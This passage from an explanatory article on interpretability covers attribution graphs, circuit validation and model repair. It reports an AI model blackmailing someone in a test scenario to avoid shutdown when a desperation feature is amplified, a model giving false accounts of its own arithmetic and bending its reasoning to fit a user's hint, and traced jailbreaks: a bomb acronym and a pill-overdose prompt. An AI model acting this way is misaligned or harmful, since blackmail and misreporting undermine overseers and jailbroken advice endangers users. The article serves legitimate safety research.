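Researchers then group related nodes by hand into *supernodes*. When a model had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the answer, so the researchers grouped the three into one supernode. They also tried clustering algorithms, but none could produce all the groupings they needed. Manual grouping makes the graph readable, but it gives researchers a lot of freedom in how they interpret it.

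The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test it against the original model. Researchers usually set a group of features to a negative multiple of their activations, because setting them to zero often changes too little. They then check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Some agreement is automatic, since the same fixed weights determine both the arrow between two features and the direct effect of the intervention. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output. They also labeled and grouped the features before measuring any effects.

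### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer, or it might work out the state first and then the capital. The attribution graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together activate features for saying "Austin". In the shortcut, arrows run directly from Dallas to Austin.

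Interventions on the original model supported the two-step route. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

The swap experiment is a stricter test because it checks for a particular new answer. The researchers traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the corresponding features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Ordinary activation patching could also change the answer by copying a whole activation from the Oakland run, but here the researchers changed only the step they had labelled. Similar swaps worked for other places, though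 places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention.

This kind of trace could also help explain wrong answers. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work in which models failed two-step questions because the second step came too late, in layers that lacked the mechanisms for it. A good graph would distinguish this failure, in which the model finds the right state but not its capital, from one in which it picks the wrong state.

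### Stated reasoning and the method behind it

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two main routes at once. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected by the same reasoning, so this account is only roughly right.

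When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations, and that its method of adding developed separately during training. Someone who relied on the model's explanation to debug a wrong sum would look for the fault in a procedure the model never used.

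The last-digit feature is also active outside arithmetic. For example, it helps predict the year in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the year depends on the volume number. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Ameisen and colleagues first mislabelled it as a feature for sums ending in 5, because numbers ending in 5 followed it in ordinary text. They corrected the label by testing all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. No such complete test exists for a feature related to refusal or deception.

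In the second case, the misleading reasoning came before the answer. The researchers gave Haiku a problem that required finding the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot readily calculate, and multiplying it by 5. The prompt also said that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. In the graph, the model got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5, to find an intermediate result that would lead to the user's answer. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the output away from 0.8.

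The researchers then changed the hint, and the written reasoning consistently ended at the new number. On a comparison problem that needed the square root of 64, the model always calculated 8, whatever the user suggested. Changing the hint requires no access to the network and is enough to show that the model's reasoning depended on the hint. The graph also shows how the model used the hint, but not why the model attended to it. The researchers were also suspicious of the answer before they looked, which makes this easier than checking reasoning nobody doubts.

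When the prompt contained no hint, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model might have done some that their method cannot detect.

### A jailbreak followed token by token

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a safety failure. The prompt contained four words whose initials spelled "bomb" and a request to put the letters together and say how to make one. Haiku wrote the word and gave one sentence of general instructions before refusing.

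According to the graph, separate groups of features promoted individual letters, and the model did not represent the whole word before writing it. Even after writing the word, the model did not connect the bomb with the request for instructions until it had begun writing "To make a bomb". To test this, the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb at the earlier point. This could make the model refuse immediately, but activating features for bombs in general could not make refusal the most likely response.

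The graph also linked the late refusal to features for the start of a new sentence. If these features matter, the model should refuse later when its response has no punctuation. Adding an instruction not to use punctuation did make the jailbreak somewhat more effective. By Zeller's standard, this explanation is closer to a diagnosis than a labelled graph alone, because it predicted behaviour on a new prompt.

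The explanation is still incomplete because the graph does not cover changes in attention. Suppressing the new-sentence features mostly led to a more direct refusal when attention was held fixed, but the model continued to comply when attention could respond. The deciding step therefore depended on a change in attention.

### How often it works, and what it misses

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own judgment rather than a measured score, and their published examples come from the successes. A developer debugging a model can't choose its failures to suit the method, so this rate matters more than the quality of the best examples.

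An experienced researcher could usually see the overall picture in a graph within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the time at a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words, while a modern model's chain of thought may run to thousands. Each graph explains just one output token. For refusals, the researchers traced the word "I", because Haiku usually opens a refusal with "I apologize".

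The graphs' biggest omission is why attention heads attend to particular words. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out the useful explanation, which is that a head attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer B to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

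The graph includes only active features, but inactive ones can matter too. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and they are on by default. Features for familiar names and known answers switch them off. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on a question about an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model made up an answer. They found the same mechanism in a natural error, in which Haiku named a paper for the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy without knowing the answer. The known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and when the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, Haiku refused to answer. The error therefore occurred partly because the features for being unable to answer were inactive. The researchers identified those features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, so they had to suspect the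 mechanism first.

Error terms can hide part of the path from prompt to output. In one representative graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest started in error terms. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% led back to the tokens. When Haiku refused a scrambled request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a particular problem for safety work, because attackers often use text unlike anything in the transcoder's training data.

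Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for tracing open-weight models. It works only on models for which someone has already trained transcoders. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, then published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features.

### Graphs made of neurons

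Two methods from 2026 avoid training a replacement model. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs from the model's own neurons and automates the grouping and labelling. ACC++, the single-run method that Franco and colleagues used on the indirect-object task, traces why attention heads attend where they do.

| | Circuit tracing | ADAG | ACC++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of the graph | Transcoder features | The model's own neurons | Attention heads and MLP layers, with signals between them |
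| Training before the first trace | Cross-layer transcoder | None | None |
| Grouping | By hand | Automatic | None needed |
| What determines attention | Not traced | Not traced | Traced |
| What drives an MLP output | Traced, apart from error terms | Traced | Not traced |

Using neurons removes the error terms caused by a transcoder's imperfect estimates. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did clearly worse than transcoder features on all their measures, but they selected neurons by activation size. ADAG selects them by their estimated effect on the output, using the simplified backward pass from the ADAG team's earlier work on neuron circuits. It traces back from the sum of the five highest logits and keeps each neuron that contributes more than 0.5% of that sum.

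For each remaining neuron, ADAG calculates an *attribution profile* made up of two lists. The first gives each prompt token's contribution to the neuron's activation, and the second gives the neuron's contribution to each candidate answer. The first list needs to cover the whole prompt because neurons often depend on distant text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

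ADAG then measures how similar two neurons are on each list, counts negative similarities as zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the results. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. Two neurons that respond to the same word but promote opposite answers therefore end up in different groups. A clustering algorithm forms the groups, though a person still chooses how many.

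As with single neurons, a language model writes candidate descriptions of each group, and ADAG keeps the most predictive one. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight groups of neurons that people had selected for the Dallas question. For descriptions of what activates a group, the average correlation between predicted and real values was 0.77 for the model and 0.78 for the expert. For descriptions of what a group promotes, it was 0.81 for the model and 0.65 for the expert. The model had an advantage because it could submit 20 descriptions and keep the best.

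On the Dallas question, the automatic version found the same two steps in Llama that Anthropic had found in Haiku. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, with a probability of 93.4%. Switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma", presumably the start of Oklahoma City, to 22.1%. Most other groups had little effect when switched off alone.

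The detailed results also include an apparent mistake. On a question about the capital of Georgia, Llama's most likely first token was "Georgia", at about 63%, with "Atlanta" at about 34%. Switching off a group labelled "state name bias" put "Atlanta" ahead, by 43.6% to 34.0%. But on the question about California, the same change reduced "Sacramento" from about 94% to 74% and raised "Los", presumably the start of "Los Angeles", to 15%. So the group that pushed towards a doubtful answer about Georgia also supported the correct one about California. These percentages cover only the first token, and "Georgia" could have been the start of a longer, correct answer.

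### Tracing dangerous medical advice

Arora and colleagues then applied ADAG to a jailbreak that Chowdhury and others had discovered automatically in 2025. In the prompt, a hurried user complains of having received "the most ridiculous advice", has five pills left over from breakfast and can't remember which to take next. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. With small changes to the wording, the rate of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 88.5%.

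The researchers traced about 150 versions of the prompt from the last token before the reply and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then switched each group off or doubled its activations while the model answered the original prompt 50 times:

| Group, as labelled by ADAG | Neurons | Harmful answers, switched off | Harmful answers, doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change to the model | – | 28% | 28% |
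| "Pills safety redirect" | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| "Ridiculous-to-introductory" | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| "Urgent medication reminders" | 51 | 0% | 52% |

The first group responds to the word "pills" and seems to steer the model towards caution. The second responds to "ridiculous", which has nothing to do with medicine. Across the versions of the prompt, harmful answers were less common where the first group contributed more (a correlation of −0.70) and more common where the second did (0.71). This agrees with the interventions, and a developer could use it to test, for example, whether other insults have the same effect.

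The group with the largest effect need not be the most useful cause to identify. Switching off the third group eliminated harmful answers, but Arora and colleagues think it mainly helps the model follow instructions in general. Its label is also not very reliable, because they call it "medical pronouns" elsewhere in the paper.

The percentages also need careful interpretation. Switching off the first group raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%, so part of the change may come from general damage to the model. The unchanged model gave harmful answers 28% of the time here but 5.5% of the time in the original study, which used a different judge model with different instructions.

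ADAG mainly saves human time. An efficient version traced 10,000 arithmetic prompts through Llama in about six hours on four processors. Tracing many prompts also made the jailbreak comparison possible, because one graph could not have shown which groups varied with the rate of harmful answers. But ADAG treats attention as fixed, so it would miss the deciding step in the "Aunt Sally" sentence, just as Anthropic's method does.

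### Tracing why a head attends

ACC++ starts from the attention score itself. Before the model turns scores into shares of attention, a head's score for attending from position d to position s is

score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions and Ω is a matrix computed from the head's weights. A standard decomposition of Ω splits this into a sum over pairs of directions:

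score = Σ_k σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

A head attends strongly when the stream at d contains u_k and the stream at s contains the matching v_k. The number σ_k sets how much each match counts. Because each stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, ACC++ can calculate how much each component contributed along each direction. In ACC++, one such contribution is a *signal*.

A signal matters only if it favours one position over the others. Suppose two positions have scores of 3 and 1, so the first gets 88% of the attention. Removing a signal that adds 2 to both scores leaves the shares unchanged, but removing one that adds 2 only to the first reduces its share to 50%. ACC++ ranks signals by their estimated effect on the final share and removes the strongest ones until the share falls below a threshold. The removed signals form the explanation. ACC++ then repeats this for the heads that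 produced them, working back through the model.

The method needs no contrast prompt or patching. For the indirect-object task in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the average graph had 87 nodes and 215 connections, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version of the method.

In the GPT-2 graph for "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", one name mover head attends to "Kelly". Four earlier heads had marked that name with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Anthropic's graph for "Aunt Sally" lacks this kind of information. The GPT-2 example doesn't show whether the same signals play the same role on other prompts.

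Many signals are harder to describe. Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if a language model judged that its description fit the signal's strongest contexts significantly more often than random ones. By this fairly lenient test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2, the largest of the three. If the share keeps falling as models get larger, most connections in a commercial model's graph would have no useful label.

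ACC++ also depends on the attention threshold, which Franco and colleagues set by a rule of thumb. When a signal comes from an MLP layer, the method doesn't trace what caused the layer to produce it. ADAG can trace that, and Arora and colleagues suggest extending it to what determines attention, but have not yet done so for neurons.

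## How to tell whether a trace is true

A trace can be wrong even if it contains no calculation errors. Attribution methods rank a model's parts for any prompt, whether or not the ranking is meaningful, and a language model can usually write a plausible label for the top-ranked parts. Researchers therefore test a proposed circuit by intervening on the model. They need several tests because a circuit can pass one and fail another.

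### What a circuit should pass

Suppose a researcher claims that 50 neurons make a model answer "Rome" in sentences about someone moving there from Oslo. D is again Rome's logit minus Oslo's. It is 4 in the full model and 0 when every neuron is ablated. These invented results would all support the claim:

| Test | What the researcher does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | Ablates every neuron outside the circuit | D is still 3.6, so the circuit preserves 90% of the effect |
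| Completeness | Ablates the circuit and leaves the rest running | D drops to 0.2, so little of the effect comes from elsewhere |
| Minimality | Removes the circuit's neurons one at a time | Every removal lowers D, so none of the 50 is idle |
| Specificity | Ablates the circuit and tries other tasks | Accuracy falls by 60 points on moving house but by 3 on arithmetic |
| Stability | Traces similar prompts separately | 45 of the 50 neurons reappear when "Ann" becomes "Tom" |
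| Prediction | Works out from the circuit how the model will treat an untried prompt | The circuit ignores "never", and the model does answer "Rome" after "Ann never left Oslo for Rome" |

Faithfulness is the most common test, but the result depends on the type of ablation. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a standard circuit-finding algorithm on the indirect-object task in GPT-2. The algorithm kept an average of 353 connections when they replaced the rest with values from a contrasting prompt, and 2,195 when they set the rest to zero.

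A circuit can also give the right output through the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoders, the kind used in Anthropic's attribution graphs, could represent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps and still match the model's behaviour.

Prediction is the hardest test to pass by accident, because the others mostly use the same kinds of prompts that produced the circuit. Wang and colleagues passed it by using their circuit to find sentences that made GPT-2 choose the wrong name.

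Ablation tests also need a comparison with random components, because removing almost any large set of parts does some damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, pick a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of parts of each type, and calculate

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If a model scores 80% normally, 70% with the random set removed, and 30% with the circuit removed, the circuit's necessity is (70 − 30) / 80 = 0.5. Without the random set as a control, the researcher would attribute the whole 50-point drop to the circuit.

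### Coarse circuits and fine ones

Li and Subramani also measured stability and specificity in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks included addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared for at least half of its prompts. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP layers, and once with single neurons:

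| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median share of one prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The coarse circuits were stable, but performance on a task dropped about as much when another task's circuit was removed as when its own was. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 parts, and 14 of these were entire MLP layers with thousands of neurons each. The neuron circuits were specific but changed from prompt to prompt. Sparse autoencoder features were as specific as neurons and only slightly more stable in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them.

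The low figure for neurons is compatible with Arora and colleagues' finding that about 200 neurons explain subject-verb agreement. Li and Subramani's smallest neuron circuits had more than 2,000 neurons per prompt, many of which probably contributed little and ranked differently each time. Arora and colleagues also studied one sentence pattern at a time.

More worryingly, the choice of attribution method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani repeated the search for coarse circuits with RelP, the method Arora and colleagues used. For the same task, the RelP circuit and the original circuit had an average overlap of only 0.23 (shared parts divided by all the parts in either circuit). The original method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

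### One task, several mechanisms

A circuit may vary between prompts because the model handles them differently. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) first tested whether standard methods would detect such differences. They mixed two unrelated tasks in one dataset and looked for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were addition and recalling what a box contains after reading, for example, "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C."

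| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on both tasks as the separate circuits, even though each separate circuit explained almost nothing about the other task. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. High faithfulness on a dataset therefore doesn't show that the model uses a single mechanism for all of it.

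Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. Both circuits worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In Qwen, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about that object and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

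The proposed remedy is to group prompts by attribution scores before looking for circuits. In all seven of the clearest cases, this mostly put the two variants into different groups. For pairs in which at least one circuit transferred, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. Grouping can therefore suggest where to look for a second mechanism, but only further tests can confirm that one exists.

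Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to find a subtler kind of variation. In GPT-2, the same name mover head copies the right name whether that name comes first or second, but the signals it receives are very different. Earlier heads mark the right name as the second item in a pair only when it comes second. When it comes first, the signals reflect looser cues, such as words in a repeated structure. In mGPT, a multilingual model, sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components but partly different signals. Someone who compared only the lists of heads would miss these differences and conclude that the mechanism was stable.

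A researcher debugging one failing prompt can therefore trace several close variants as well, and limit any claim about the circuit to the variants on which it passes the tests.

### Parts that make up for a missing one

Some problems would remain even with perfect measurements, such as *self-repair*, in which other components compensate for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues found an early example in GPT-2's backup heads. Later studies found similar effects in larger models, and researchers generally described them as a response to damage.

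In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of this compensation comes from some later components that always oppose an important one, and that ablation removes this opposition rather than triggering a new response. They tested this on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, using a task of judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

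Instead of only switching these neurons off, they varied the strength of the signal, λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation. At −1 it has the activation from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between. If later components respond in proportion, the contribution of each one should follow a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component adds independently of the neuron, and γ measures how strongly the component follows the neuron. A component with a negative γ is a *counterweight*.

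In a made-up example, the neuron contributes 4λ to the logit difference, a counterweight contributes −λ, and everything else contributes 2. Normally λ = 1, so the total is 4 − 1 + 2 = 5. At λ = 0 the total is 2. It drops by only 3, although the neuron was contributing 4, because the counterweight's −1 also goes to zero.

Of the 81 later components that the neurons could affect, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well. If a component were a backup that switched on only after damage, its response would have stayed flat and then risen. However, Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task and chose components whose output vectors involved words for truth or falsehood. They also found that the linear relationship held only within the neuron's normal range.

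*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a pattern that partly fits this explanation. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt in Pythia-410M, heads that had suppressed the copied answer almost stopped doing so, and backup heads contributed more. The backup heads did not contribute more when the researchers cut only their direct connections from the ten heads. At least some of the compensation therefore travels through other components, so it is hard to predict from any single connection.

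Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant, whether the compensation is constant or a response to damage. Researchers can reduce this risk by varying the component's strength and by ablating suspected backups at the same time, but they have to find the backups first.

### Different circuits that fit the same data

Chen and colleagues looked for competing explanations of how GPT-2 does the indirect-object task. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total, and shared only 96. Each circuit alone favoured the right name over the wrong one in every test sentence. With either circuit removed, the rest of the model was right about 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

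Both circuits passed the tests for faithfulness and completeness. Removing the first circuit broke the task even though about 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. Across 20 searches, the circuits had only 11 connections in common.

Chen and colleagues explain this mathematically. Each connection's contribution to the answer is roughly a term in a sum, and different sets of terms can add up to nearly the same total. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 parts out of 100, and a language model has far more than 100 parts. The sums don't have to match exactly, since the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one.

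A stricter target reduces the ambiguity. With another method that compared only the right and wrong answers, the least similar circuits from different random starts overlapped by 6%. When the circuit had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, the lowest overlap was 34%. Anyone debugging a model should therefore look for a circuit that reproduces as much of the model's output as possible, though this still doesn't guarantee a unique circuit.

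Chen and colleagues believe that all these circuits are active when the model runs normally, but their smallest circuit gives some reason to doubt this. It has only three connections: from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to a head in a late layer, and from that head to the output. It still outputs the right name 86.7% of the time, even though the head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found to push against the right answer in the full model.

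Nothing in the circuit guides this head's attention, so it probably attends to all the words about equally and lowers the score of each name. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so John's score falls more and the circuit answers "Mary". If so, the circuit gets the right answer by counting names, which is not how the full model does the task. Zeroing everything else has produced a working mechanism that the full model may never use.

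The effect of removing a connection can also depend on which others are removed. In the full model, removing any one of these three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, meaning that the model usually preferred the wrong name. Someone who removed one connection at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, from eight for three connections to more than a quadrillion for 50.

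A cause can also be too widely spread to name. If 1,000 neurons each contribute 0.004 to a logit difference of 4, ablating any one of them changes the difference by 0.1%. A researcher can describe the neurons as a group only if they share something besides their effect on this answer.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to train models that are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections and training was less able to spread a concept over many parts.

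The researchers tested the model on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without letting performance fall below a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit needs only nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. Mean-ablating everything outside the circuits preserved performance on the tasks, while ablating only the circuits severely damaged it.

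A circuit for closing brackets in Python lists also passed a prediction test. The model has to tell whether it is inside one list or a list within a list. It does this by detecting opening brackets, averaging the result over all the preceding text, and checking whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that two kinds of input would fool the model. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close too many lists, while a very long list should lower it and make the model close too few. Both did fool the model, and the long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could use the mechanism to work out which inputs would fail and why, much as a programmer uses a debugger.

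The researchers chose which circuits to interpret by hand based on how simple they looked, and each one took about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also had other functions. The researchers accept that more capable models may do complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description".

Another test found problems with the circuits themselves. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. It then tried an absurd task, in which the model had to write "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The removal procedure found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule.

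The author also looked for circuits that choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. In the examples used for the search, one person was always a man and the other a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender, and many did. On sentences about two people of the same gender, these circuits were almost always wrong, while the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%.

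The post used zero ablation, and its author thinks the mean ablation used at OpenAI might have given more faithful circuits. A researcher commenting on the post suggests a stricter test that also ablates random or deliberately unfavourable selections of the parts outside the circuit, since a true circuit should keep working whichever of them are missing. The stricter test is needed because, with enough parts to choose from, a search can find a set whose removal has effects that happen to cancel out.

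In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reported that many single weights in sparse models have a clear explanation, which is not true of ordinary models. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the best models. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned to translate between their activations. When they changed the type of quotation mark represented in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. This method could eventually help debug models people already use, but so far they have tried it only on two simple tasks in a four-layer model.

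### Whether the comparison with debugging survives

Lee and colleagues argue that the comparison with debugging holds only where researchers have a stable causal unit, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. The measurements from 2026 suggest that the first two are often missing. Neuron circuits change from prompt to prompt, coarse circuits affect every task, and competing circuits can pass the same tests.

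They also rate four kinds of method on whether their claims can be proved wrong, reproduced and used for prediction. None clearly meets all three standards. Probes do best, with one "yes" and two "maybes", while sparse autoencoders get two "maybes" and a "no". These ratings are the researchers' own judgments and don't cover circuit tracing separately.

The usual reply is that an explanation can be incomplete and still be useful. Chen and colleagues regard the circuits they find as real causes, though not the only possible ones, and Li and Subramani still consider circuit discovery useful if researchers claim less for it. Lee and colleagues themselves describe a partial success. Developers of a tool called Sieve amplified features related to regular expressions, a notation for searching text, and a model got better at programming tasks that required regular expressions.

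Ordinary debugging doesn't require a unique explanation either. Zeller's programmer could have fixed the output by correcting the array size where the main program passed it on or inside the sorting routine. The programmer needed a claim that the next run could show to be false. Researchers can make such claims about a network if they state in advance which prompts a circuit covers, what an intervention should do, and how much larger its effect should be than that of the same intervention on random parts. ADAG's account of the pill jailbreak partly meets this standard, because doubling the activations of the neurons that respond to "ridiculous" made harmful answers much more common. That result would be useful even if other neurons could have the same effect.

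This reply works for claims that a component contributes to a failure, but not for claims that nothing else does. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour usually needs to establish both. If a second mechanism can produce the same behaviour, disabling the first may fix every prompt the developer tries and still leave the model able to fail on others.

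## From a located cause to a repair

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer of a language model was almost no help in choosing where to edit it. Many researchers who edit these models had expected to find the layer that stores a fact and change it there, just as Zeller's programmer corrected the sorting program where the trace ended.

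### Where a fact is and where to change it

They tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. To locate each fact, they used activation patching: they corrupted the subject with noise, then restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. They then edited the model to give a particular false answer instead, using ROME, a method that changes one matrix in one MLP layer.

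ROME achieved on average 99% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability at layer 6, its default, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing placed in that layer (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. If tracing showed where to edit, the correlation should have been positive. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

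Erasing or strengthening a fact gave much the same result. Hase and colleagues suggest that a model accumulates a fact over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. In their view, finding where a model carries a fact is separate from finding where a change would best alter its answer. A successful edit also cannot show where the fact was if the same edit works at nearly any layer. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) addresses this problem. The 2023 experiments covered only short factual prompts and whole layers, so finer methods might do better.

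In May 2026, Anthropic reported early results on the related problem of predicting which features will change a model's behaviour. In one example, two features responded to the word "green" and promoted similar tokens. Both were active when the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, but only inhibiting the second changed the answer, from green to red. The first mainly influenced later features for hex codes, which programmers use to specify colours. Inhibiting it changed the model's answer for the hex value of green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

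The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to guess which. A perfect ranking would score 0, and random ordering would average 0.5. The model scored 0.446 when it saw the usual descriptions, which list the texts that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes, and 0.355 when it also saw which later features each one influenced. A developer who uses labels to choose which of several similar features to repair may therefore do little better than chance, and knowing the connections helps only modestly.

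The choice matters for safety too. The researchers tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a fictional scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Haiku normally refuses. Amplifying one feature made it blackmail, and that feature was the only one tested whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it.

### Four ways to act on a cause

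Suppose a developer has traced the invented error about Ann, who "quit Oslo for Rome", to the neuron that pushes the model towards Oslo. There are four kinds of repair:

| Repair | What the developer does | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering or switching off | Holds the neuron's activation at 1 while the model runs | The fault itself, which returns without the intervention |
| Editing weights | Shrinks the neuron's output vector | Other components that produce the same answer |
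| Changing the training | Trains further, with a penalty on whatever the neuron represents | Anything the penalty doesn't measure |
| Changing the data | Removes the examples that taught the model this use of "quit", then retrains | Anything the model learned elsewhere |

### Steering while the model runs

Steering with a vector v changes the residual stream h to

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and direction of the change. The vector can be a feature's direction or a neuron's output vector. It can also be a *persona vector*, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced in 2025 to represent a character trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to make things up. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows their procedure:

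1. Write pairs of instructions that encourage and discourage the trait.
2. Collect the model's answers to the same questions under both, and use a judge model to keep those that clearly show or lack the trait.
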